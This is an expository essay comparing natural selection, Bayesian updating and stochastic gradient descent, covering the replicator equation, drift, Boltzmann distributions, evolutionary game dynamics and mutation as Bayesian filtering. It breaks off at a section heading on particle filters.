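# Natural selection as Bayesian updating and stochastic gradient descent as approximate posterior sampling

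## Bayes' rule, selection and gradient training: the concepts needed

In natural selection, heritable types that leave more offspring become more common in a population. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. It repeatedly adjusts a network's numerical parameters to reduce its errors on a set of examples. Both processes make improvements in small steps without anyone planning the result. Their equations also resemble those of Bayesian inference, the branch of statistics that treats learning as revising probabilities in light of data.

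The resemblance to Bayesian inference is stronger in some cases than in others. Over a single generation, selection changes the shares of types in a population by the same formula that Bayes' rule uses to change the probabilities of hypotheses. Over long periods, and under assumptions that need checking case by case, an evolving population or a network in training settles into a pattern of random variation that resembles the result of a Bayesian calculation. This raises the question of whether two processes that improve by trial and follow equations of inference are the same kind of process.

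The evolutionary biologist Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives one general expression for the change in a set of parameters (a force times a metric, plus bias, plus noise) and obtains natural selection, Bayesian updating and SGD as special cases. Frank concedes that the expression at first only divides change into named parts, so any explanation has to come from what one puts into them. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, accepts the algebra but not the conclusion that selection is therefore inference. In Iacovacci's view, the match with Bayes' rule covers only selection without mutation in an infinite population, and many systems grow proportionally and are then rescaled without inferring anything. Other results link evolution to SGD without using Bayes' rule. For example, according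 to *Direct From Darwin* (2026), Kucharavy and colleagues have shown that one class of evolutionary algorithm becomes SGD in a limit.

### Bayes' rule

Suppose a lamp goes out because either the bulb has failed or the fuse has blown. Bulbs fail about four times as often, so the starting probabilities are 0.8 for the bulb and 0.2 for the fuse. These starting values are the prior. The owner then notices that a radio on the same circuit is silent too. If the fuse has blown, the probability that the radio is silent is, say, 0.95, since it might have a battery. If only the bulb has failed, that probability is 0.05. These two numbers are likelihoods. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true.

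Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.04 for the bulb and 0.19 for the fuse. The products sum to 0.23, and dividing each by that sum gives the posterior, the probabilities after the data: 0.17 for the bulb, 0.83 for the fuse. In general, for hypotheses $H_i$ and data $D$,

$$P(H_i\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_k P(D\mid H_k)\,P(H_k)}.$$

The denominator, called the normalising constant, is the same for every hypothesis, so it doesn't affect their ranking, but it causes most of the practical trouble. With two hypotheses it is a simple sum. When the hypotheses are all possible settings of a complicated model, it becomes an integral with no closed form, as Farris (2026) points out in *Using Statistical Mechanics to Improve Real-World Bayesian Inference*. Statisticians then sample from the posterior instead of computing it, by running a random process that visits each setting roughly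 in proportion to its posterior probability. This is why random processes with known long-run behaviour are so important here.

### Selection, mutation and drift

The basic model of selection has a population divided into types. Type $i$ makes up a share $x_i$ of the population and has fitness $w_i$, the factor by which it multiplies in one generation. After one generation its share is

$$x_i'=\frac{w_i}{\bar w}\,x_i ,$$

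where $\bar w$ is the mean fitness: the average of the types' fitnesses, each weighted by its type's share.

If a tenth of a bacterial population doubles each generation while the rest just replaces itself, mean fitness $\bar w$ is 1.1 and the doubling type grows from 10% to about 18% of the population in one generation. Each type's new share is its old share times its fitness, divided by $\bar w$. Biologists call this the replicator equation, and it has the form of Bayes' rule, with shares in place of the prior and fitness in place of the likelihood. Shalizi (2009) used this analogy in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* to study how posteriors converge.

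The equation cannot create a new type, because a share of zero stays at zero. New types come from mutation, a copying error that makes an offspring differ in type from its parent. Models usually represent mutation with a table, the mutation matrix, which lists the fraction of each parent type's offspring that belongs to each type.

The replicator equation also treats shares as exact, which they would be only in an infinite population. In the Wright–Fisher model, each generation instead has $N$ individuals, each of which copies a randomly chosen member of the previous generation. Because each generation is a finite sample of the last, shares change at random even when all types are equally fit. This is called genetic drift, and it is weaker in larger populations, as *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* explains. For a type at 50%, the standard deviation of the change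 in one generation is about 16 percentage points when $N$ is 10 and half a point when $N$ is 10,000. Real populations have uneven family sizes, crashes and other irregularities, so biologists use an effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift. This is usually smaller than the actual number of individuals.

Drift can make a population uniform. In the closely related Moran model, where a copy of one individual replaces another at each step, the whole population eventually converges on a single type, as Suchow, Bourgin and Griffiths (2017) note in *Evolution in Mind*. If new mutations are rare, a population therefore spends most of its time nearly uniform and occasionally switches from one type to another.

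### Stochastic gradient descent

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which can be written as one long list $\theta$. The loss $L(\theta)$ measures how badly the network does on the training data, averaged over all examples. The gradient of the loss is its slope with respect to each parameter, and moving against the gradient lowers the loss. Computing the slope over the entire dataset is expensive, so SGD estimates it from a small random batch of examples. In the notation of Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, one step is

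$$\theta(t+1)=\theta(t)-\epsilon\,\hat g_S(\theta(t)),$$

where $\hat g_S$ is the slope estimated from a batch of $S$ examples and $\epsilon$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. The difference between the batch slope and the full slope is the gradient noise. It averages to zero, and its typical size falls as $1/\sqrt S$.

Suppose the data are the two numbers 1 and 3, the model is a single number $\theta$, and the loss on each example is half the squared distance between $\theta$ and that example. The average loss is lowest at $\theta=2$, where its slope is zero. But a batch of one example gives a slope of either $+1$ or $-1$ there, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the next step moves $\theta$ to 1.9 or 2.1. Because of this noise, $\theta$ gets close to the best value but keeps moving around it as long as the learning rate stays fixed. The classical way to make it settle is to shrink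 the learning rate over time.

### A particle in a bowl

A marble in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, but a bead a few thousandths of a millimetre across, in water, never does, because water molecules keep knocking it about. Physicists can make a similar bowl with optical tweezers, in which a focused laser beam pulls a transparent bead toward the centre of the beam. Like a spring's pull, the force grows with the bead's distance from the centre.

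After a short while the bead's position no longer depends on where it started. The bead still moves, but the probability of finding it at any given place has stopped changing. A distribution over states that a random process leaves unchanged once it has been reached is a stationary distribution. For the bead at position $z$ it has the Boltzmann form,

$$P(z)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\left(-\frac{U(z)}{T}\right),$$

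where $U$ is the energy (the height of the bowl's wall at that point), $T$ is the temperature in units that absorb Boltzmann's constant, and $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Each extra unit of energy divides the probability by the same factor, and a higher temperature makes that factor milder. For a spring-like trap the formula gives a bell curve whose variance is the temperature divided by the stiffness of the trap. The tutorial *Optical Tweezers* (2020) has measurements for a bead about two micrometres wide. When the laser power went from 2.3 to 9.2 milliwatts, the stiffness rose from 13.6 to 56 piconewtons per micrometre, which means that the bead's typical excursion shrank from about 17 nanometres to about 8.5.

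SGD near a minimum can be pictured the same way, with the loss as the bowl and gradient noise as the molecules, and Mandt and colleagues build a sampler on this picture. The analogy is imperfect because thermal noise has the same strength everywhere and in every direction, while gradient noise depends on the data and the current parameters.

A stationary distribution requires only that as much probability flows into each state as flows out. Detailed balance asks for more: every transition must be as frequent as its reverse. If $K(a\to b)$ is the chance that a system in state $a$ moves next to state $b$, the condition is

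$$P(a)\,K(a\to b)=P(b)\,K(b\to a)$$

for every pair of states. A token that always moves from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A spends a third of its time in each place, so its distribution is stationary, yet no move ever occurs in reverse. Stirring the water would do something similar to the bead. Where detailed balance does hold, it is a great convenience, since the relative probability of two states follows directly from the chances of moving between them.

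### Reading a posterior as an energy

The Boltzmann formula also runs backwards. Martins, Malavazi and colleagues (2025), in *A brief introduction to fluctuation theorems*, recover the shape of a laser trap by recording where the bead goes, making a histogram and taking minus the logarithm: rarely visited places are high on the wall. The same step works on a posterior. Define the energy of a parameter setting as

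$$U(\theta)=-\log\big[P(D\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)\big],$$

and the posterior is exactly the Boltzmann distribution at temperature 1, with the normalising constant of Bayes' rule as $Z$. *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (2012) uses this definition to turn statistical problems into simulated mechanics. In the lamp example the bulb has energy $-\log 0.04\approx 3.22$ and the fuse $-\log 0.19\approx 1.66$. The probable hypothesis sits lower in the bowl.

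The Metropolis rule is a simple way to build a process whose stationary distribution is this posterior. It proposes a random move, always accepts it if the energy falls, and otherwise accepts it with probability $\exp(-\text{rise}/T)$. In the lamp example at temperature 1, the rule always accepts a proposed move from "bulb" to "fuse", and accepts one from "fuse" to "bulb" with probability 0.04/0.19, or 0.21. The process spends 83% of its time at "fuse" and 17% at "bulb". Since 0.83 times 0.21 equals 0.17, it moves equally often in each direction.

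A tempered posterior generalises the ordinary posterior by raising the likelihood to a power $\beta$. A power above 1 gives the data more weight. In the lamp example, squaring the likelihoods raises the probability of the fuse from 83% to about 99%, just as a second, independent piece of equally strong evidence would. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) uses this definition, with $\beta$ as an inverse temperature. Farris instead raises the product of likelihood and prior to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature. At $T=\tfrac12$ this gives the fuse only 96%, because it also squares the prior, which favours the bulb. For a model of how platinum responds to heat and pressure, Farris obtained better predictions at $T=0.24$ than from the ordinary posterior, which fitted the data too loosely.

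A training loss can also serve as the energy. If the loss on each example is its negative log likelihood plus its share of the negative log prior, then the average loss times the number of examples equals $U(\theta)$. The parameters that minimise the loss then maximise the posterior. An optimiser is used to find that point, whereas a sampler must draw parameters from the whole region around it in proportion to their posterior density.

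Any distribution that gives every state some probability has an energy in this sense, so the rewriting alone doesn't show that a particular process, such as SGD on a particular network, has the posterior as its stationary distribution. Showing that requires a separate argument about the process.

### Two places where a probability can live

When 83% of a bacterial population belongs to one type at a given moment, 0.83 is the probability that a bacterium picked at random then is of that type. There is only one bead, and it is in one place at a time, so its distribution describes how often it visits each place over a long time, or how often it turns up there if the experiment is restarted many times.

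For the bead, one long run usually gives the same distribution of positions as many repeated runs. As *Optical Tweezers* points out, the Boltzmann formula strictly applies to a large collection of independent particles, but in practice the histogram comes from a single trajectory. The substitution is safe because the position of the bead in the weakest trap loses its correlation with earlier positions in about 1.4 milliseconds, and the recording lasts ten seconds. If there were two wells with a high wall between them, a particle might never reach the second well in a single run, since the time it needs to escape from a well typically grows exponentially with the height of the wall.

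An evolving population has two probability distributions. The first is the shares of types in the population at a given moment, which the replicator equation describes. The second arises because a population that is nearly uniform most of the time also behaves like the bead. It is how often the population consists of each type, measured over many thousands of generations or across many separate populations. A theorem about one distribution does not by itself establish anything about the other. Results about free fitness, a quantity that balances fitness against drift, concern the second.

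Ordinary SGD has only the second kind of distribution. At each step there is one list of parameters, with no rivals holding shares of a population. The distribution comes from the sequence of values during a long run, or from the different networks produced by repeated runs with different random batches and starting points. Frank draws a similar line between a population of parameter lists at one time and a sequence of them over time, but calls SGD a "quasi-population method" because each step averages over a sample of slopes. That seems too loose a use of "population", since the members of a batch are training examples, all evaluated at the same $\theta$, and not candidate networks whose shares could grow or shrink.

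### What a mode of learning is

To compare the processes beyond their equations, this report also uses the term "mode of learning", meaning the mechanism by which a system produces candidates, tests them and retains the results. This definition leaves open whether two processes described by the same equation must share a mode of learning.

This way of talking owes much to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *Kinds of Minds* (1996) ranks creatures on a "Tower of Generate-and-Test". Darwinian creatures are on the ground floor. Mutation and recombination generate them blindly, and the better designs survive testing in the world. Skinnerian creatures, one floor up, try out behaviours during their lives and repeat those that bring reward. Popperian creatures test options against an inner model of the world before acting, so a bad option can fail without killing them. Dennett puts simple neural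 networks with the Skinnerian creatures and agrees with the psychologist B. F. Skinner that conditioning by reward extends natural selection rather than merely resembling it.

Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, reads Dennett as claiming that every adaptive improvement depends on some generate-and-test process, and adds a kind of creature that does not fit this account. Such an animal can learn a correlation between two events, such as a bell and food, without trying anything out. Even the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, with 302 neurons, can learn in this way. Learning therefore need not be trial and error, and classifying SGD as trial and error requires an argument. Mutation produces variants regardless of whether they will help, and the variants are tested afterwards through reproduction. SGD instead uses the data to compute a direction before changing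 the parameters, and then keeps the new parameters whether or not the loss has fallen.

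## The replicator equation and Bayes' rule

Side by side, the replicator equation and Bayes' rule look like this:

$$x_i'=\frac{w_i\,x_i}{\sum_k w_k\,x_k},\qquad P(H_i\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_k P(D\mid H_k)\,P(H_k)}.$$

Every term on the left has a partner on the right.

| Selection | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|
| Share before selection, $x_i$ | Prior, $P(H_i)$ |
| Fitness, $w_i$ | Likelihood, $P(D\mid H_i)$ |
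| Mean fitness, $\bar w=\sum_k w_k x_k$ | Marginal likelihood, $P(D)$ |
| Share after selection, $x_i'$ | Posterior, $P(H_i\mid D)$ |

The marginal likelihood is another name for the normalising constant: the probability of the data, averaged over all the hypotheses.

Shalizi and Harper worked out this correspondence independently in 2009. Shalizi wanted to know how Bayesian updating behaves when every hypothesis is false and each observation depends on earlier ones. Shalizi found the theorems by thinking of the hypotheses as competing replicators, but wrote them up in standard statistical language and put the evolutionary version in an appendix. Harper's *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2010) starts from evolutionary game theory, which studies populations in which each member's success depends on which others it meets.

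The idea has a physical model from 1877, when Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin, used a box of beads to demonstrate selection in a lecture. *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference* (Campbell, 2016) describes the box. The beads in the top compartment form the distribution of a trait among the parents. They drop into a second compartment, where a divider cut to the shape of relative fitness diverts some of them out of sight. The survivors form a new distribution in a third compartment. Statisticians have since rediscovered the box and use it to teach Bayes' theorem.

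### Only the ratios of fitness matter

Suppose a population consists of types A, B and C, with these shares and fitnesses:

| Type | Share before | Fitness | Product | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.476 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.429 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.095 |

The products add up to 1.05, the mean fitness, and dividing each product by this total gives the new shares. Type A's share falls slightly even though the type exactly replaces itself, because the mean fitness is above 1.

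A fitness of 1.5 can't be a probability, but halving all three fitnesses gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25, which can be. Halving doesn't change the outcome. The products become 0.25, 0.225 and 0.05, their sum is 0.525, and the new shares are again 0.476, 0.429 and 0.095. The halved fitnesses are survival probabilities if every parent produces two young and the types differ only in how often the young survive. Someone who picks a newborn at random and then learns that it survived should believe with probability 0.429 that it belongs to type B. In this case, the identity is a fact about conditional probability and doesn't depend on an analogy.

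But dividing the original fitnesses by 100 would also have worked. The "data" would then be a rare event with probabilities 0.01, 0.015 and 0.005. Since only the ratios of 2 to 3 to 1 affect the result, the equation doesn't determine what counts as the population's data. For Campbell, the evidence is the proportion of ancestral traits that make it into later generations, which is close to the newborn reading. Other writers take the data to be the state of the environment, such as a wet or a dry year. On Campbell's reading, the shares record which types survive, while on the environmental reading they might also carry information about the weather.

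### Selection over many generations

A Bayesian who receives several observations multiplies their likelihoods together, and selection over several generations multiplies fitnesses. After $t$ generations a type's share is proportional to

$$x_i(0)\,w_i(1)\,w_i(2)\cdots w_i(t).$$

If the fitnesses in the table stay fixed, type B makes up 97% of the population after ten generations, and type C about one individual in 90,000. Each generation, the population's size is multiplied by its mean fitness. Its total growth therefore corresponds, apart from a factor shared by all types, to the probability that the Bayesian gave to the entire series of observations by averaging over the hypotheses.

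In a fluctuating environment, the type with the highest average log fitness eventually dominates, even if another type has a higher average fitness. For example, suppose one type always has fitness 1.1, while another alternates between 2 and 0.5. The second has a higher average fitness, 1.25, but each bad generation cancels a good one. After twenty generations, the first type has grown by a factor of 6.7, while the second has returned to its original size.

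Statisticians have a measure that fits this situation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a distribution $q$ from a distribution $p$:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The divergence of $q$ from $p$ is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. If the data come from $p$, it gives the average rate at which evidence builds up against $q$. Shalizi proves that, under conditions on the prior and the data, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses whose divergence from the true source grows most slowly, even if all of them are wrong. A worse hypothesis loses weight exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference between its divergence growth rate and that of the best hypothesis. In evolutionary terms, selection without new variation drives the population toward the types with the highest long-run fitness and reduces its diversity. The theorem requires each type to have a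 definite long-run fitness. If a type's past performance were no guide to its future performance, neither selection nor Bayesian updating could converge.

There may be no best type. In Shalizi's example, the data are a string of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length. Each hypothesis is a model that predicts the next symbol from a fixed number of past symbols. No such model can reproduce the rule exactly, but models that use more past symbols come closer. The posterior therefore keeps shifting to models that use more symbols, and each model eventually loses its weight. The posterior's predictions still converge on the right probabilities, but it keeps giving a positive probability to a single 1 between two 0s, which can never occur.

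Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025), in *Redefining Fitness*, bring the divergence into evolution directly. They write the fitness of type $s$ in environment $e$ as

$$w_s(e)=\alpha(e)\,p(e\mid s),$$

where $p(e\mid s)$ is a forecast attached to the type, a probability for each possible environment, and $\alpha(e)$ is a payoff factor that is the same for all types and so cancels out of the shares. If the environments occur with true frequencies $p(e)$, the long-run growth rate of type $s$ is

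$$\overline{\ln\alpha}-H-D\big(p(e)\,\|\,p(e\mid s)\big),$$

where $\overline{\ln\alpha}$ is the average logarithm of the payoff factor and $H$ is the entropy of the environment, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Only the last term differs between types, so the type with the most accurate forecast wins.

Their worked example has two types and two environments. Each type doubles in its own environment and halves in the other, which corresponds to $\alpha=5/2$ and a forecast of 80% for the type's own environment. Suppose environment 1 occurs 70% of the time. Neither type's forecast is right, but type 1's is much closer, with a divergence of 0.028 compared with 0.583 for type 0. Over twenty generations, fourteen of them in environment 1, type 1 grows by a factor of 256 and type 0 shrinks by the same factor. If the two types start in equal numbers, type 1 ends up outnumbering type 0 by 65,536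 to 1.

Bettencourt and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the shares of the types come to match the environment, which here would mean 70% and 30%. Their supporting calculation averages the end states of two populations, one that only ever meets environment 1 and another that only ever meets environment 0. But repeatedly applying the replicator equation to a single population that meets both environments leaves it with only one type.

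This convergence on the best forecaster is not in itself evidence that selection is inference, because it comes from multiplying the weights, and the multiplier need not be a probability. Shalizi points out that all but one of the main theorems would carry over to a different loss function, as long as a multiplicative rule updated the weights and the average loss converged.

### When fitness depends on the rest of the population

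So far fitness has depended only on the type and its environment. Often it also depends on how common each type is in the population. A rare colour may protect a moth from birds that have learned to look for the common one. Biologists call this frequency-dependent fitness. The replicator equation allows it, but in Bayes' rule the likelihood doesn't depend on the prior. The chance that a blown fuse silences a radio is the same however strongly its owner suspected the fuse beforehand.

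Suppose there are two types, each with a fitness of 2 minus its own share of the population. When the first type has a share of 0.2, its fitness is 1.8 and the other's is 1.2, a ratio of 3 to 2. When its share is 0.8, the ratio is 2 to 3. A Bayesian who updated this way would count the same evidence in favor of a hypothesis with a low prior probability and against one with a high prior probability.

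This is why Shalizi and Harper both treat Bayesian updating as a special case of the replicator equation. Shalizi calls it "an extra simple case" because likelihoods change from one observation to the next but do not respond to the current posterior. Frequency-dependent selection can still be written as a Bayesian update, but the likelihood must then depend on the whole previous distribution, as *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) explains. For a single generation this only relabels the terms, but over many generations it no longer separates what the evidence supports from what the learner already believed. Mutation and small populations, discussed later, add further departures from Bayes' rule.

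Harper found a link to inference that holds under frequency dependence. Game theorists call a mix of types $\hat x$ an evolutionarily stable state if, whenever the actual mix $x$ differs slightly from it, $\hat x$ would have a higher mean fitness than $x$ under the resulting conditions. Harper proves that a state containing every type is evolutionarily stable if and only if the divergence $D(\hat x\,\|\,x)$ falls in each generation when $x$ is near $\hat x$. In the example with two types, the stable state is the even mix. If the first type starts with a share of 20%, its share rises to 27% and then 34%, and the divergence falls from 0.223 to 0.116 to 0.056.

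Harper compares $\hat x$ to the true distribution in statistics. The comparison is strained, because the true distribution doesn't depend on what the statistician believes, whereas the even mix in the example is only the point at which the two types' effects on each other balance. Not every population has such a state. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Two populations that play it under the usual replicator equation cycle forever, and the sum of their divergences from equilibrium stays constant. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré, 2026) credits this result to Akin and Losert.

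### Bayesian updating in two-player games

The main subject of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues is a single agent that plans its move in a game, so no population evolves. One set of shares describes how far the agent leans towards each of its own actions, another set describes what it expects of its opponent, and the two update each other before anybody moves. The authors keep the replicator rule in its continuous-time form and change only the quantity that serves as fitness. Let $A_{ik}$ be the payoff of action $i$ against the opponent's action $k$, and $y_k$ the probability of $k$. The standard fitness is the expected payoff, and the alternative replaces each probability by its logarithm:

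$$\sum_k A_{ik}\,y_k\qquad\text{or}\qquad\sum_k A_{ik}\ln y_k .$$

The second expression is a log-likelihood if one reads the payoffs as counts. Action $i$ then stands for the hypothesis that the opponent will make move $k$ exactly $A_{ik}$ times.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard version ends in mutual defection, but the logarithmic version ends in mutual cooperation. Two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defection is the dominant action because it has the higher payoff whatever the other player does. Suppose the opponent cooperates half the time. The expected payoff is 1.5 for cooperation and 3 for defection. The logarithmic score instead ranks cooperation by the likelihood of three cooperative moves, which is 1/8, and defection by the likelihood of five cooperative moves and one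 defection, which is 1/64. Cooperation therefore scores higher, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that it does so against every mixed opponent.

This is hardly an argument for cooperation. A high payoff counts against an action here only because a prediction with a larger count is less probable. In the Harmony game, where cooperating is always best for both players, the same rule leads to mutual defection, and the paper warns against treating the Bayesian version as superior. The reversal also depends on a detail of the formula. The full probability of a set of counts includes a factor for the different orders in which the moves could occur, which the formula omits. With that factor restored, the reversal just survives at the payoffs above, but adding 20 to every payoff, which makes no difference to the game, then removes the reversal for some mixtures of moves.

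Where no action dominates, the two versions behave similarly but have different tipping points. In one Stag Hunt, hunting stag yields 5 if the other player does the same and nothing otherwise, while hunting hare always yields 3. If both players start equally confident that the other will hunt stag, the standard dynamics lead to stag when that confidence is above 60%, and the logarithmic dynamics when it is above 43%. In both versions the starting point can permanently decide the outcome, whereas Bayesians with different priors tend to converge as evidence accumulates.

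For the comparison with Bayes' rule, it matters more whether the ordinary expected payoff can also be read as an average log-likelihood, with a fixed forecast of the opponent's moves attached to each action. For an agent with two actions, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this works only if neither action dominates the other. If one action is better against every possible move, its forecast would have to give every move a higher probability than the other action's forecast does, which is impossible because the probabilities in each forecast must add up to one. With three or more actions, the reading can fail even without dominance, and it fails for almost every game in which the agent has more actions than its opponent.

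This is consistent with the halving trick, because any list of fitnesses can serve as the likelihoods of one event. The problem arises only when each type must have a single set of probabilities that covers all the events that might have happened.

### A match of labels, or inference?

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, called the Bayesian analogy, as it then stood, "little more than a match of labels". One can call the initial population the prior and the later one the posterior, but Frank thought this gave no significant insight into selection. Frank left open whether someone could develop the analogy into something useful.

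Frank's own preference was for information theory. With fitnesses held fixed, selection raises mean log fitness by exactly

$$D(x'\,\|\,x)+D(x\,\|\,x').$$

For types A, B and C above, both sides equal 0.125. The usual Bayesian measure of the information gained in an update is the first term alone, here 0.059, so Frank's quantity differs from the Bayesian one. Frank also warns that such numbers measure the amount of information but not what it is about. Interpreting them requires connecting them to a particular trait of the organisms.

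Campbell uses this work to argue against its author. Campbell holds that information makes sense only relative to a model that assigns probabilities and changes when evidence arrives, so a theory of selection in terms of information is already a Bayesian theory. Bayesian inference is any process that uses Bayes' theorem to accumulate knowledge from evidence. Selection does this, with the genome as the model and competing variants of a gene as the hypotheses, so it is literally inference. The physicist E. T. Jaynes had said that probability theory describes human inferences, but Campbell argues that the definition should be widened to include nonhuman agents.

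Much of this argument depends on the definition. If three savings accounts hold 500, 300 and 200 pounds, and their balances change in one year by factors of 1.0, 1.5 and 0.5, their shares of the total exactly match the table for A, B and C. Iacovacci had objected in general terms that proportional growth need not be inference. Either the accounts reason about something, or inference requires a further condition. Campbell's most likely candidate for that condition is that a genome accumulates knowledge that helps its bearers continue to exist. That may well be true, but it would have to be established with biological evidence, because the formula is the same for the accounts.

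It is also unclear what claim type B would represent if it were treated as a hypothesis. A probability of 0.83 for the fuse reflects uncertainty about whether the fuse blew or the bulb failed. A share of 0.429 involves no such uncertainty, because types A, B and C all exist at the same time.

Frank's other complaint, that the analogy had not proved useful, has held up less well. Shalizi had already used it to carry ideas usefully from evolution to statistics, a direction Frank's verdict on selection did not cover. In biology, *Fitness and Overfitness* (Rappeport, 2025) applies a result from learning theory to organisms. A hypothesis flexible enough to fit almost any data has to spread its probability thinly, so a Bayesian tends to favour hypotheses about as complex as the problem requires. Rappeport uses the name "overfitness" for the corresponding handicap of organisms that are too complex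 for their environment. The analogy gives biologists a pattern to look for, which is that the complexity of organisms should evolve to match that of their environment.

### Defining fitness as a likelihood

Bettencourt and colleagues also use the identity to redefine fitness. They argue that if fitness just means reproductive success, then it is circular to say that fitter types reproduce more. That definition also makes fitness depend on luck, so a well-camouflaged butterfly that a bird happens to eat before it breeds has a fitness of zero, and a conspicuous one that survives by chance counts as fitter. They instead define fitness by the formula $w_s(e)=\alpha(e)\,p(e\mid s)$ given earlier, so that a fit type is one with a good statistical model of its environment.

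Philosophers of biology had already explained the unlucky butterfly without Bayes' rule, by defining fitness as a disposition to leave offspring rather than the number actually left. Bettencourt and colleagues adopt this definition. The circularity is harder to remove, because that requires finding $p(e\mid s)$ without first counting offspring. In the example of the two environments, Bettencourt and colleagues obtain it by rescaling the payoffs, and they leave direct measurement to future work. The "forecast" $p(e\mid s)$ describes how well each plant in a field copes with, say, a drought. It isn't a probability in the everyday sense, because the drought is equally likely for all of them.

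The theorem about dominant actions also causes a difficulty here, because the same algebra applies. Suppose one type has fitness 2 in wet years and 1.2 in dry years, and another has 1.5 and 1.0. Whatever factors $\alpha(e)$ one chooses, the first type gets the higher probability for both kinds of year, so the two forecasts cannot both add up to one. The formula can be saved by adding a third kind of year that never occurs and giving it the leftover probability. But the only reason to assign the weaker type that forecast is that it leaves fewer offspring, which is the circularity the definition was meant to avoid. Many harmful mutations raise this problem, since they weaken their carriers in every environment.

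To support their claim, those who define fitness as a likelihood would have to measure the forecasts from the organisms' traits, such as how well a butterfly's wings match the local tree bark, and then predict which type wins under a new mixture of environments. That prediction would also have to be more accurate than one from an ordinary table of each type's fitness in each environment. Supporting Rappeport's proposal would take an experiment in which over-complex organisms lose out in simple surroundings for the reason learning theory gives, and not merely because extra machinery uses energy. Campbell needs a condition that selection meets and the savings accounts do not. A sceptic who wants to defend Frank's verdict must show that each supposed gain was available without Bayes' rule. This is easy for the growth rates, which, as Bettencourt and colleagues acknowledge, were already known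 from the mathematics of gambling.

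## Adding mutation and finite numbers: evolution as filtering

Just as selection alone cannot bring back a missing type, Bayes' rule can never revive a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero, however strongly the data favour it. Mutation can produce the missing type. The replicator–mutator equation therefore adds the mutation matrix to the replicator equation:

$$x_i'=\frac{1}{\bar w}\sum_j x_j\,w_j\,Q_{ji}.$$

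Here $Q_{ji}$ is the fraction of type $j$'s offspring that belong to type $i$. Each parent type contributes offspring in proportion to its share and its fitness, and $Q$ divides those offspring among the types. If all offspring are exact copies, the formula reduces to the replicator equation.

In the earlier bacterial example, type B starts at 10% of the population and doubles each generation, while type A just replaces itself. Selection raises B to 18.2%. If 5% of each type's offspring belong to the other type, B loses 5% of its 18.2% and gains 5% of A's 81.8%, which brings it to 21.4%. If B had been absent at the start, selection would have left it at 0%, but mutation would have brought it to 5%. Bayes' rule cannot raise a prior of 0%, whatever the likelihoods, so a generation with mutation is not an application of Bayes' rule to a fixed set of hypotheses.

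### Inference about something that moves

Akyıldız, in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, showed that statisticians do the same calculation when they estimate something that can change over time. They use a hidden Markov model, in which a state that nobody sees directly changes from one step to the next with known probabilities. Each step produces an observation whose probability depends on the current state.

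Suppose a shoal of fish is in either the north or the south bay of a lake, and each night it has a 5% chance of moving to the other bay. An angler thinks there is a 10% chance that the fish are in the south bay, and then notices something that is twice as probable if they are there. Bayes' rule raises the 10% to 18.2%. Because the fish may move overnight, the angler should put the chance that they will be in the south bay tomorrow morning at 21.4%. The arithmetic is the same as for the bacteria.

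In statistics, filtering alternates between a correction step, which uses the observation, and a prediction step, which allows for movement. Selection corresponds to the correction step and mutation to the prediction step. The replicator–mutator equation describes the population just after mutation, so its shares correspond to the angler's forecast for tomorrow. Akyıldız uses the name mutator–replicator equation for the one that describes the same population just after selection. Its shares correspond to the angler's belief about today.

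The filter also shows how a probability can rise from zero. An angler who is certain that the fish are in the north bay today still gives the south bay a 5% chance for tomorrow, because the fish may move. The evidence that they aren't in the south bay today still holds.

Mutation also makes the effects of past selection fade. If B keeps its advantage, its share after mutation levels off at about 91%, whether the advantage has lasted fifty generations or fifty thousand. If A then becomes the type that doubles, B falls below half within three generations. Under selection alone, if the two types start with equal shares and B has the advantage for twenty generations, A needs the advantage for another twenty to make the shares equal again.

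For this reason Akyıldız compares evolution to tracking rather than learning, where learning means estimating the fixed parameters of a model. Under mild conditions, the influence of past environments on a filter's state decays exponentially fast, so only recent ones affect its current state. Mutation rates might themselves evolve, but Akyıldız would count that as tracking too. Ancient adaptations are consistent with this view because they persist only while the environment still favors them and selection keeps removing mutants that lack them.

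Pathiraja and Wacker (2025), in *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics*, proved the correspondence for continuous time and for traits that vary continuously, such as body length. In their model, an organism's fitness falls with the squared mismatch between one of its features and a moving target, which corresponds to the noisy data. If fitness also depends on how close the organism is to the population's average, the shares no longer follow the correct filter. This can help when the filter's assumptions are wrong. For linear models with Gaussian noise and an unknown constant error in the assumed movement, the right amount of this dependence minimises the long-run error and makes the population's spread an accurate measure of that error.

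### Particle filters and finite populations

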